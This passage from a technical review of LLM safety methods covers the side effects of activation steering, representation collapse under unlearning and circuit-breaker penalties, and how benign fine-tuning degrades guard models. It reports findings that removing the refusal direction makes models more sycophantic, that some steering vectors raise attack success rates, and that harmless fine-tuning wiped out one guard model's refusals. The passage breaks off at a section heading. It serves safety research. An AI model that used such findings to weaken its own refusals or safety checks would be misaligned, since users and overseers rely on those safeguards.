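Steering did have an advantage over DPO when data was scarce. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 200 filtered pairs, flow-based steering reduced the ASR under refusal suppression to 0.274, compared with 0.335 for DPO and 0.349 for the original model. With all 5,406 pairs, DPO reduced it to 0.003 and flow-based steering to 0.256.

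## Does steering change unrelated behaviours, and can this be predicted?

Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes others too, including some with no obvious connection to it. A developer can often predict the direction of the largest changes, but not reliably enough to skip testing. The common quick check of comparing a new steering vector with the refusal direction can miss a large effect on refusal.

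### Measuring the side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects all the others on Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours included empathy, writing unit tests and strictness in refusing. Each steering vector was a difference of means over about 50 pairs of prompts, where one prompt expressed the behaviour and the other suppressed it. The results below concern the vectors that reliably changed their own behaviour, 52 on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen.

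They added each vector at one middle layer, at five strengths from negative to positive that kept the text coherent. At each strength, the model answered each of 96 prompts four times. The prompts included vague requests, broken code, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. This produced about 128,000 answers per model.

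For steered behaviour $i$, measured behaviour $j$ and prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line to the scores $s$ as the strength $\alpha$ increased. The slope of that line, averaged over the $P = 96$ prompts, gives one entry of what they call the cross-effect matrix:

$$\hat\beta_{ijp} = \frac{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)\, s_{jp}}{\sum (\alpha - \bar\alpha)^2}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \hat\beta_{ijp}$$

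Suppose a model is steered with a thoroughness vector at strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and one answer at each strength scores 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.5 for initiative. The best-fit line through these points has a slope of 0.012 / 0.001 = 12, so steering raises initiative by 0.48 points over the full range of 0.04. Ong and colleagues counted an effect only if the average slope differed significantly from zero after correcting for the thousands of pairs they tested.

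By this standard, 33% of the pairs on Gemma 3 4B showed an effect, and about 50% on the other two models. A typical vector therefore changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median effect was moderate, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007.

The scores depend heavily on the judge model. A second model from another family largely agreed with the judge, but human evidence for the scores is limited. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement with the judge met the preset standard for only four, including harmful-intent detection.

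### Elaborate or terse

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. Vectors at one end of this pattern made responses more elaborate, with unprompted suggestions, examples and step-by-step explanations, while vectors at the other end made them terse. Many side effects are therefore versions of the same change, which should make them easier to predict.

Differences in length explained at most 19% of the variance, so the pattern probably doesn't arise mainly from the judge giving longer answers higher scores. It seems to come from steering itself, because the leading pattern in the scores of unsteered answers explained only 9 to 10% of the variance.

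Safety behaviours followed this pattern less closely in the Gemma models than in Qwen. Measured by squared size, the pattern accounted for 41% and 43% of the significant effects on four core safety behaviours in the two Gemmas, and 60% in Qwen. A developer who steers Qwen only to make its answers longer or shorter should therefore also test its safety.

### Vectors for safety behaviours

On Gemma 3 4B, steering harmful-intent detection affected only 9 other behaviours, while steering initiative affected 36. This may be because stronger detection of harmful intent would rarely change an answer about, for example, broken code. However, the count may miss effects that appear only on risky requests. Of the 96 prompts, 16 were borderline-harmful, so a change of 0.6 points confined to those would average 0.1 across all prompts, about the smallest effect the study could typically detect.

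Other vectors related to safety had much broader effects. One of the 67 behaviours is explaining the policy behind a refusal. Steering this behaviour on the same model raised initiative by 1.09 points, the strongest side effect Ong and colleagues found there, and made advertising copy less punchy. The vector probably captures explanation in general, because explaining a refusal is one kind of explanation.

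There is less direct evidence about the refusal direction. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) removed it from three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and looked for changes in other behaviour. Reasoning hardly changed, but the models became more sycophantic (quicker to agree with the user) and more inclined to prolong conversations. Moral judgement got much worse on Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed on Qwen2.5-7B. Steering only when a condition was met reduced the side effects but did not eliminate them.

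Siu and colleagues did not try adding the refusal direction, because earlier work had found that this makes models refuse everything. Canesse and colleagues likewise found that steering every prompt towards refusal noticeably harmed performance on benign requests. It is still unknown whether steering a model towards refusal also makes it less sycophantic or worse at judging moral questions.

Side effects are hard to predict from the meaning of the behaviours. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) reports that steering against sycophancy did not consistently improve refusal of harmful requests, though a model that is less eager to please might be expected to refuse them more often. Steering towards sycophancy changed refusal little. In Ong and colleagues' data, the similarity between the written descriptions of two behaviours was also almost useless for predicting side effects.

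### Why similar vectors need not have similar effects

Ong and colleagues tested whether steering vectors that point in similar directions have similar effects. The cosine similarity between vectors explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%.

One reason is that side effects are often asymmetric. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this. No symmetric measure of similarity $f$ can predict such a pair, whatever function $g$ turns similarity into a forecast:

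$$\hat M_{ij} = g\big(f(v_i, v_j)\big) = g\big(f(v_j, v_i)\big) = \hat M_{ji},$$

$$\text{but } M_{ij} > 0 > M_{ji}, \text{ so at least one forecast has the wrong sign.}$$

This argument is sound, but it explains only some of cosine's errors. When the two effects in a pair have opposite signs, a symmetric measure can still predict one of them correctly. If 18 to 26% of these two-way pairs have opposite signs, such a measure could in principle predict the sign of about 87 to 91% of their effects correctly. Cosine did much worse, even on the effects it ranked as largest, so most of its errors must have other causes.

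The failure matters most for safety checks. Before using a politeness vector, for example, a developer might compute its cosine similarity to the refusal direction and take a value near zero as a sign that refusal will stay the same. This check works only if vectors with a higher cosine increase refusal more, but Ong and colleagues found correlations of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 between the cosine and the measured effect on refusal. The upper ends of the 95% confidence intervals were only 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19.

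*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) appears to contradict this. In five of the six models it tested, vectors that pointed along the refusal direction lowered the success rate of attacks and vectors that pointed against it raised the rate, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Li and colleagues used fewer vectors than Ong and colleagues and measured success under attack, while Ong and colleagues scored answers to ordinary and borderline prompts. These differences may explain the conflict, but nobody has tested this directly.

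On the question of a zero cosine, the two studies agree. Li, Fastowski and colleagues also removed the refusal component from each vector $v$:

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

The new vector's cosine with the refusal direction $\hat r$ is exactly zero, but in models above 3 billion parameters, removing the component along $\hat r$ reduced the vectors' average effect on attack success by only about 15 to 25%. The model may use several directions for refusal, or its later layers may turn the remaining vector into something that affects refusal. A cosine near zero is therefore no evidence that a vector does not affect refusal, although a strongly negative cosine is still a reason to worry.

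*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a more precise repair, which learns which component of each vector weakens safety and subtracts it. These components were similar across behaviours but not identical. On Qwen2.5-7B, a sycophancy vector raised the average ASR by 10.6 points, and subtracting a component averaged over other behaviours cut the increase to 4.7 points. Subtracting the component learned for that vector brought the ASR below its unsteered level, so the repair works best when the component is learned separately for each vector.

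### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' own forecast follows the vector through the model. It needs no steered answers:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers, score them for all 67 behaviours, and record the hidden states at the layer where steering would happen and at a layer four or five further on.
2. For each behaviour $j$, train a linear probe $r_j$ that predicts its score from the later hidden state.
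3. Fit a matrix $W$, the propagation map, that predicts the later hidden state from the earlier one.
4. Forecast the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ as

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

A positive result means that steering should strengthen behaviour $j$, and a negative one that it should weaken it.

This forecast can be asymmetric because the vector that produces a behaviour and the probe that detects it can point in different directions. In a simple example where $W$ leaves every vector unchanged, thoroughness has the vector (1, 0) and the probe (0.6, −0.8), while uncertainty disclosure has (0.6, 0.8) for both. Steering towards thoroughness then changes uncertainty disclosure by 0.6, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure changes thoroughness by 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.6 in either order, so it can't capture this asymmetry.

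Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50 to 58% of the time. But raw cosine similarity, applied in the same way, was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant on any model.

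The propagation map has a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a new vector, from the most suppressed behaviour to the most amplified. Its forecasts had an average rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine. It can also forecast effects on behaviours that have no working vector.

The propagation map predicts the direction of a side effect better than its size. It flagged only 18 to 23% of the largest tenth of effects, but it got the direction right for at least 90% of those it flagged. The size of a side effect depends mainly on the measured behaviour, since some behaviours change easily whatever the developer steers. Knowing which behaviours change easily predicts size better than the map does, but finding out requires steering the model many times.

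Forecasts for safety behaviours were weaker still. On four core safety behaviours, the rank correlation was 0.18 on Gemma 3 4B and 0.23 on Qwen2.5-7B. On a broader set of ten, it fell to 0.11 and 0.07, and the forecasts did worse than assuming every vector has the average effect. A developer could reasonably use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but a forecast that shows no problems is not a good reason to skip a refusal test.

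### Steering against a plain instruction

Some side effects may be worth accepting if steering does something a written instruction can't. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* using SteerScope, a test suite with 15 metrics. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, and a judge scored how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2.

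Eleven of the metrics measure side effects, including fluency, relevance to the question, mathematics, social bias, attack success and false refusals. Yang and colleagues put them on a common scale and averaged the losses. Some steering methods made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of these methods also had greater average side effects. Side effects generally grew as the steering got stronger.

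Such an average depends on how the metrics are weighted, so they repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In at least 99.8% of the draws, no other method beat prompting on both counts. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, this still held in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

They trained the methods on English data, then tested them again on the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives three examples, with the English result before the arrow and the average of the other languages after it. All changes are relative to the unsteered model in the same language, on the scale from 0 to 2. DiffMean is the difference-of-means method, and A-PSR is a learned method that acts at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token.

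| Model | Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 2B | A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | DiffMean | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompting | 1.08 → 1.08 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | A-PSR | 1.41 → 1.42 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
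| Gemma 2 9B | DiffMean | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.67 | 0.14 → 0.20 |

The intended effect mostly carried over to other languages, but the answers often got worse. With DiffMean on the smaller model, the concept score rose as much as in English, but relevance and fluency fell more than twice as much.

The concepts in SteerScope come from a list of features that sparse autoencoders found in Gemma 2. Most have nothing to do with safety, so the results don't show how a refusal vector would rank. The warning about languages probably does apply to refusal vectors, because most of them are also differences of means or close variants. A developer who computes one from English prompts should test benign requests in every language the service supports.

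The advantage of prompting is less likely to carry over to safety systems, because attackers write prompts designed to override a system's instructions, and nobody in these tests was trying to stop the model from mentioning the concept. A low average side effect also does not reliably predict few false refusals. Methods that did well on most other metrics did not tend to do well on false refusals, and some of the rank correlations were negative.

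## What is representation collapse, and do safety penalties cause it?

Mei and colleagues warn that a strong penalty on hidden states can cause representation collapse. Researchers use that term for several different things, and a model can show one without the others. RMU's loss requires harmful states to merge, while RR's only allows it. Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of collapse in a model trained with either penalty. Even if harmful states did merge, this would not necessarily hurt benign users.

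### Losing general information

The term was already in use for ordinary fine-tuning. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) says representations collapse when a pretrained model's hidden states lose generally useful information during fine-tuning. For example, a model fine-tuned to sort film reviews into positive and negative might stop encoding most other things about a sentence.

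"Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" measures collapse by testing what a simple classifier can still read from a model's internal states. It rejects the distance between old and new states as a measure, because adding the same constant to every state changes that distance but loses no information. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to judge sentiment, froze it, and trained a new linear layer on top for each of six other language tasks. Standard fine-tuning gave worse results than the alternatives they tried. They also fine-tuned the model on three more tasks in turn and tested sentiment again after each. The sentiment scores fell with standard fine-tuning and held up better with their own method, R3F, which penalises the model when a little random noise in its input changes its predictions.

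Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, work with the same idea. Their method, REPINA, adds this term to the fine-tuning loss:

$$\hat R = \min_{\phi\in\Phi}\sum_x \big\|h_{\theta_0}(x) - \phi(h_\theta(x))\big\|_2^2$$

The function $\phi$, chosen from a set $\Phi$, maps each new state to an approximation of the original. If $\Phi$ contains only the identity function, the term resembles the retain loss in RMU and RR. If $\phi$ can be a small neural network, the states can shift or change scale without increasing the term much, as long as the originals can still be recovered.

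Take the two harmful states from the first example, (4, 6) and (6, 6). If training divides both by ten, $\phi$ can multiply by ten and the penalty is zero. If training moves both to the same point, $\phi$ must have the same output for both. The best output is (5, 6), which leaves a penalty of 2.

Razdaibiedina and colleagues also wanted a measure that needs no extra tasks. They computed the dot product of every pair of states, took the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the resulting matrix, and averaged the $k$ largest in two ways:

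$$\text{GM-}k = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\Big)^{1/k}, \qquad \text{HM-}k = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\Big)^{-1}$$

Both are close to zero when the states lie along fewer than $k$ directions. The table compares these measures with probing scores for BERT-large. After the model was fine-tuned on one task, a new linear layer was trained on 12 others. Higher is better for all the measures and scores.

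| Fine-tuning method | Probing score | GM-5 | GM-20 | HM-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.4 | 396 | 14 | 38 |
| R3F | 38.5 | 397 | 13 | 38 |
| REPINA, $\phi$ fixed | 48.1 | 584 | 22 | 55 |
| REPINA, $\phi$ a small network | 47.1 | 463 | 13 | 32 |

When $\phi$ was a small network, REPINA preserved nearly as much information for other tasks as the stricter version, but its states were less diverse than after standard fine-tuning by two of the three eigenvalue measures. A researcher relying on HM-10 would have diagnosed collapse despite the fairly good probing results. R3F did slightly worse than standard fine-tuning here, contrary to its inventors' results. However, Razdaibiedina and colleagues used a different model and did not tune the learning rate for each method.

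### Why distance is a poor measure

Mei and colleagues define collapse through distance alone. It occurs when

$$\|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2 < \epsilon \quad \text{for all harmful inputs } x_1, x_2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number to which they give no value. The definition covers harmful inputs only, so it leaves open what happens to benign ones.

It also depends on scale. The states (4, 6) and (6, 6) are 2 apart. Dividing both by ten puts them 0.2 apart, so they count as collapsed when $\epsilon$ is 0.5, even though multiplying by ten recovers them exactly. (The model might still behave differently, because later layers would add outputs of the usual size to much smaller states.) GM-$k$ and HM-$k$ have the same flaw, since dividing every state by ten divides both measures by 100.

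Judging collapse by the distance between hidden states can also miss a collapse. This mistake matters more for RR, which often makes hidden states much longer. For example, the states (1000, 0) and (1000, 1) are 1 apart, so they have not collapsed by this standard. But attention and the MLP rescale each state before using it. When rescaled to a length of 5, these two states are only 0.005 apart, and the model would have great difficulty distinguishing them.

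Effective rank avoids the scale problem. In the form given by *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026), it uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the states' covariance matrix, which measure how much the states vary in each direction:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

If the states vary equally in four directions, the effective rank is 4. If they vary in two directions but one has 99% of the variance, it is 1.06. Dividing every state by ten scales every $\lambda_i$ by the same factor, so the shares $p_i$ and the effective rank don't change.

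Effective rank can also miss collapse, because the covariance ignores the average state. The four states (100, 1), (100, −1), (101, 0) and (99, 0) vary equally in both directions, so their effective rank is 2, the highest possible in two dimensions. Yet every pair has a cosine similarity above 0.999. A model trained with RMU could show the same pattern if its harmful states ended up at the target plus a little random noise. It therefore helps to report the average cosine between pairs too, as *The JEPA Paradox in Language* does. *SADL* (2026), another paper on collapse during training, adds the scale of the states and the error of predictions made from them.

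A model with low-rank representations can still work well. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) describes an image classifier that was 90.35% accurate on a standard test even though its stable rank, a measure dominated by the single strongest direction, was close to 1. Its effective rank was above 10. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) deliberately projected a language model's hidden states into a smaller space. This kept enough information for safe behaviour and made the model less vulnerable to attacks that manipulate hidden states.

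### What each penalty requires

RMU pulls every harmful state towards the fixed target $cu$. Averaged over $m$ states, the two-part split that Shkabrii and colleagues found in its penalty is, leaving out a constant factor,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j\|h_j - cu\|^2 = \|\bar h - cu\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_j\|h_j - \bar h\|^2,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average state. For the states (3, 4) and (6, 6) and the target (8, 6), the average penalty is 16.5. Of this, 13.25 comes from the distance between the average state and the target, and 3.25 from the spread of the two states around their average.

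The last term is also half the average squared distance between pairs of states. If $L$ is the average penalty, then

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\|h_i - h_j\|^2 \le 2L.$$

So RMU can't reduce its penalty to zero without causing collapse as Mei and colleagues define it, at least at the chosen layer and on the training texts. How close training gets to zero depends on the settings. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, for example, the loss failed to converge at later layers.

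Small changes to the target remove this requirement. Adaptive RMU scales the target to each state's original length, so with a multiple of 5, it moves harmful states of lengths 5 and 6 to $25u$ and $30u$. These targets are 5 apart, so they pass the distance test, but they point in the same direction and become identical once the next layer rescales them.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant whose target is the original state plus a random vector. If that vector is the same for every state, the loss reaches zero when every harmful state shifts by that vector, which leaves the distances between them unchanged.

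RR's rerouting loss is zero when each harmful state is at least 90 degrees from its own original, and it never compares one harmful state with another. Suppose two harmful states start at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The loss is zero if both move to (0, 0, 1), which is complete collapse, but it is also zero if they swap places, which preserves the distance between them.

Training might well produce something in between. If it adds the same large vector (0, 0, 10) to both states, they become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10). The rerouting loss falls from 1 to about 0.1, and the distance between the states doesn't change, but their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.99. A linear probe could still separate them perfectly. After rescaling, however, the model's next layer would receive only a tenth of the original difference. This counts as collapse if the definition is based on cosine similarity, but not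 if it is based on distance or linear separability.

| Penalty | Harmful states at the lowest loss | Do distances have to vanish? | Do directions have to merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | One fixed point | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive RMU | One line out from the origin | No | Yes |
| Original state plus one shared vector | The old arrangement, shifted | No | No |
| RR | Anywhere at 90° or more from their originals | No | No |

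The Representation Bending loss has no minimum to list in the table, but one of its terms directly rewards the model for making hidden states from harmful text point in the same direction. This term therefore encourages directions to collapse, though the other terms may prevent it.

### When merging would hurt benign requests

Suppose a model can no longer distinguish a request for a nerve agent from a request for ransomware. It should refuse both, so its users lose little. Merging the representations of two harmful requests is a problem when the requests need different answers. Someone asking about methods of suicide should get support, while someone asking for a bomb recipe should get a plain refusal. If the two hidden states are identical, every later layer produces the same output for both.

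Benign requests are at risk when their states lie close to harmful ones. Suppose RMU has to move the harmful state (4, 6) to the target (8, 6), while a benign neighbour at (4, 5.9) should stay where it is. The two start 0.1 apart and should finish about 4 apart, so training has to increase the distance fortyfold. If it can't, the neighbour moves towards the target too, or the harmful state stays too close to where it was.

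Shkabrii and colleagues created an extreme case of such overlap. They taught Llama-3.2-1B the occupations and university subjects of 1,024 fictitious people, then tried to make it forget the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their subjects. RMU removed the occupations, but accuracy on the subjects fell from 99% to 19%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. Trying other layers and settings did not close the gap.

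Shkabrii and colleagues' method, PINT, kept accuracy on the subjects at 97% and made the model forget the occupations about as well. Its penalty measures the statistical dependence between a hidden state and the next token, and is zero when the state gives no information about which token comes next. Merging all the states would bring the penalty to zero, but so would rearranging them so that nearby states belong to unrelated tokens. They also prove that a small RMU loss implies a small PINT loss, but not necessarily the reverse. Collapse is therefore one way to make a model forget, but it does unnecessary damage when related knowledge has to survive.

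PINT also worked on a much larger model, Llama-3-70B. It reduced the model's accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6% (guessing gives 25%), while its MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points.

The experiment with fictitious people is the best evidence that merging can damage benign answers, but it is indirect. Shkabrii and colleagues infer the merging from the loss and illustrate it with a schematic drawing. PINT also differs from RMU in another way, because it acts on the final layer. A real service would rarely need to forget one fact about a person and keep another. A more realistic test would pair a question about storing bleach safely with a request to make toxic gas from it, since the two share most of their vocabulary.

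The damage seems smaller when there is less overlap. In Zephyr-7B, RMU mainly reduced performance on the benign subjects closest to the hazardous knowledge.

### The missing measurements

Mei and colleagues assert that penalties cause collapse, but none of their experiments tests this. Their two plots of hidden states show the activator and router of their own system, which leaves the language model unchanged. They also prove that a loss modelled on RR's pushes vectors to an angle of 90 degrees or more. The proof does not support their claim about collapse, because harmful states can also meet that condition by swapping places, without collapsing.

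Zou and colleagues compared each state with the original model's state for the same prompt and tracked its length. These measurements can't show whether the states for different harmful prompts converged. *Beyond Forgetting* describes RMU as collapsing the states of hazardous text, but this refers to what the loss is designed to do.

Shkabrii and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary text to predict the next token from a model's hidden states, then applied them to text the model was supposed to have forgotten. The probes recovered more tokens from that text in models trained with RMU and the other methods than in models trained with PINT. This suggests that RMU had not erased everything, but the researchers reported the best result from any layer, and that layer could come before the one where RMU acts.

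Researchers could test this directly, with little compute, by running several hundred varied harmful prompts through Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after RR training and comparing effective rank, average cosine similarity and scale at each layer. A probe trained to identify the subject of each prompt would show whether the representations still contained that information after training. Repeating the measurements on similar benign prompts would show whether any collapse had spread to them.

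### Collapse in guard models

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse effect, whether harmless fine-tuning damages the hidden states that a guard model uses to recognise harm. A guard model is a separate model that screens requests before they reach the main one. The researchers fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca, with no safety penalty, and compared the last layer's hidden states before and after.

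They used three main measures. The drift ratio compares the part of a state's movement that lies along 32 "safety directions" with the whole movement:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|U^\top(h_\theta - h_{\theta_0})\|}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_\theta - h_{\theta_0}\|}$$

The columns of $U$ are the safety directions. If a state moves by 4 along them and by 3 at right angles to them, the total movement is 5 and the ratio is 4/5 = 0.8.

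The Fisher score divides the distance between the average harmful state $\mu_h$ and the average benign state $\mu_b$ by the typical spread $\sigma$ within the two groups:

$$FS = \frac{\|\mu_h - \mu_b\|}{\sigma_h + \sigma_b}$$

In the first example, the group averages are 5 apart and the spreads are 1 and 1.41, which gives a score of 2.1. Dividing every state by ten would not change the score.

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) asks whether the prompts still have the same relations to one another. Subtract the average state, write the dot products of all pairs of prompts into a table $K$, do the same for the original model to get $K_0$, and compare the two tables as if each were one long vector:

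$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, K_0\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|K_0\|}$$

It is 1 if training only shifted, rotated or uniformly rescaled the states, and lower if training rearranged them. If all the states become identical, $K$ contains only zeros and the formula becomes 0/0, which software may report as 0.

| Guard model | Refusals of harmful prompts (%) | Drift ratio | Fisher score | Distance between group averages | CKA with original |
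|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85 → 0 | 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.00 | 12.19 → 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5 → 15 | 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 35 → 5 | 0.65 | 0.97 → 1.01 | 11.03 → 7.94 | 0.83 |

Hossain and colleagues interpret the Granite result as complete collapse. They suggest that guard models store safety in a few very distinctive directions, which makes them efficient but brittle. But the exact zeros are suspicious. The cosine between old and new states was also 0.00, and a last layer that returned only zeros would produce all of these figures. In that case, the drift ratio of 0.77 would describe only the original states. The training lasted fewer than 200 steps and affected the other two models far less, so a numerical fault is a serious possibility. The brittleness explanation also fits the starting scores poorly, because WildGuard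 had the most clearly separated groups and kept them.

WildGuard is a real example of the scale problem. The distance between its group averages fell by 28%, which Hossain and colleagues take as a sign that the boundary had eroded. But the Fisher score rose slightly, so the spread within the groups must have fallen by about 31%. The states had mostly shrunk, and harmful and benign prompts were as well separated as before, relative to their spread. WildGuard still became less safe, with its ASR rising from 9.2% to 17.1% in a larger test that used another model as judge, so something other than this separation must have failed.

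LlamaGuard had the same CKA as WildGuard, but its refusal rate rose. This weakens the claim that CKA and the Fisher score reliably predict safety. However, the refusal rates are weak evidence because they come from only 20 prompts and a keyword search, which classed 90% of the original LlamaGuard's answers as neither refusing nor complying.

The drift ratios should also be interpreted with caution, even though 0.51 and 0.65 in the two larger models are far above the roughly 0.09 that a random movement would give. Hossain and colleagues derived the 32 safety directions partly from the variation within each group, using only 58 different prompts. The directions therefore cover much of the ordinary variation among those prompts, and fine-tuning on almost anything might move the states along them.

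Hossain and colleagues' remedy is itself a penalty on hidden states. During the harmless fine-tuning, it discourages movement along the safety directions, especially those where the states are large. Granite's refusals recovered to 75% and its CKA to 0.98. WildGuard's ASR fell to 3.6%, below its original level, but they did not report how often the repaired models flagged benign requests.

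## How far do benign representations shift, and when does the shift matter?

The size of the shift in a benign hidden state is a poor predictor of harm. A large shift can leave the answer unchanged or even make a wrongful refusal less likely, while a small one can do harm if later layers are very sensitive to its direction. In mixture-of-experts models, even a tiny shift can send a token to a different expert.

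### Two criteria that can disagree

Mei and colleagues describe two kinds of shift. The first is the displacement of a single benign input $x^+$, which they count as an unintended impact when

$$\|h(x^+) - h'(x^+)\|_2 > \delta,$$

where $h$ is the original hidden state and $h'$ the modified one. The second is a shift of the whole distribution of hidden states, from $P$ to $P'$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P') > \gamma.$$

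Here KL compares two distributions of hidden states instead of next-token probabilities. Mei and colleagues give no values for $\delta$ or $\gamma$ and measure neither quantity.

A model can fail the test of how far each state moves and still pass the KL divergence test. Suppose training swaps the states of the two harmless prompts from the first example, (1, 3) and (3, 1). Each state moves by 2.8, but the set of states is unchanged, so the KL divergence is zero. If the later layers received no other information, the model would answer each prompt as if it were the other.

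The reverse can happen too, which is a problem for the retain loss. For two Gaussian distributions in $d$ dimensions, with means $\mu, \mu'$ and covariances $\Sigma, \Sigma'$, *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* (2024) gives the standard formula

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\Big[\log\tfrac{|\Sigma'|}{|\Sigma|} - d + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma'^{-1}\Sigma) + (\mu'-\mu)^\top\Sigma'^{-1}(\mu'-\mu)\Big].$$

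If the covariances are equal, the logarithm is zero and the trace is $d$, so only the last term remains. For a shift of length $a$ along a principal direction with variance $\sigma^2$, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{a^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A shift of size $a = 1$ produces a divergence of 0.005 in a direction with variance 100, and a divergence of 50 in a direction with variance 0.01. The L2 retain loss is 1 in both cases, so training with it doesn't favor the first shift over the second. A small retain loss does limit the divergence to at most $a^2/(2\sigma^2_{\min})$, but this bound is too loose to be useful if the states hardly vary in some direction.

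Real hidden states are not Gaussian, but the assumption of equal covariance holds exactly at the layer where plain steering acts, because steering adds the same vector to every state.

### Estimating the divergence

Computing KL directly requires knowing how densely the states fill each region of the space. According to *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026), the number of samples needed to estimate this density generally grows exponentially with the dimension.

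A common method estimates the density from the distance between each state and its nearest neighbours. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) analyses this method for entropy, a closely related quantity, and finds that the error bound includes a term $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ samples in $d$ dimensions. With a million samples, that term is 0.25 in 10 dimensions and 0.997 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, where halving it would take $2^{4096}$ times as many samples. The true error may be smaller if the states occupy far fewer dimensions, but the method is already unreliable at modest dimensions. In a test on binary images, *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) found that its KL estimates were reliable at about 6 to 15 dimensions and increasingly too low above that. The true shift could therefore be large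 even when the estimate is below $\gamma$.

Researchers mostly use substitutes. *TrustMix* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which divides a deviation in each direction by the usual variance there:

$$D(x) = (h(x)-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu)$$

For a shift in the mean, half the squared Mahalanobis distance equals the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance. But the distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, and a matrix estimated from 1,000 prompts in 4,096 dimensions has no inverse. The smallest variances also affect the distance most and are the hardest to estimate.

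*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) projects states onto their two main directions of variation and tracks how far the average moves. This takes little compute, but it covers only the directions with the most variance, so it would miss the shift measured at 50 in the Gaussian example. *N-GLARE* (2025) instead measures how much of a state lies outside the subspace that holds most of the variation among benign states. Another substitute, the Bhattacharyya distance, measures the overlap between two clusters. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) uses it to compare safe prompts with harmful ones, but it could also compare benign states before and after an intervention.

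### What the later layers do with a shift

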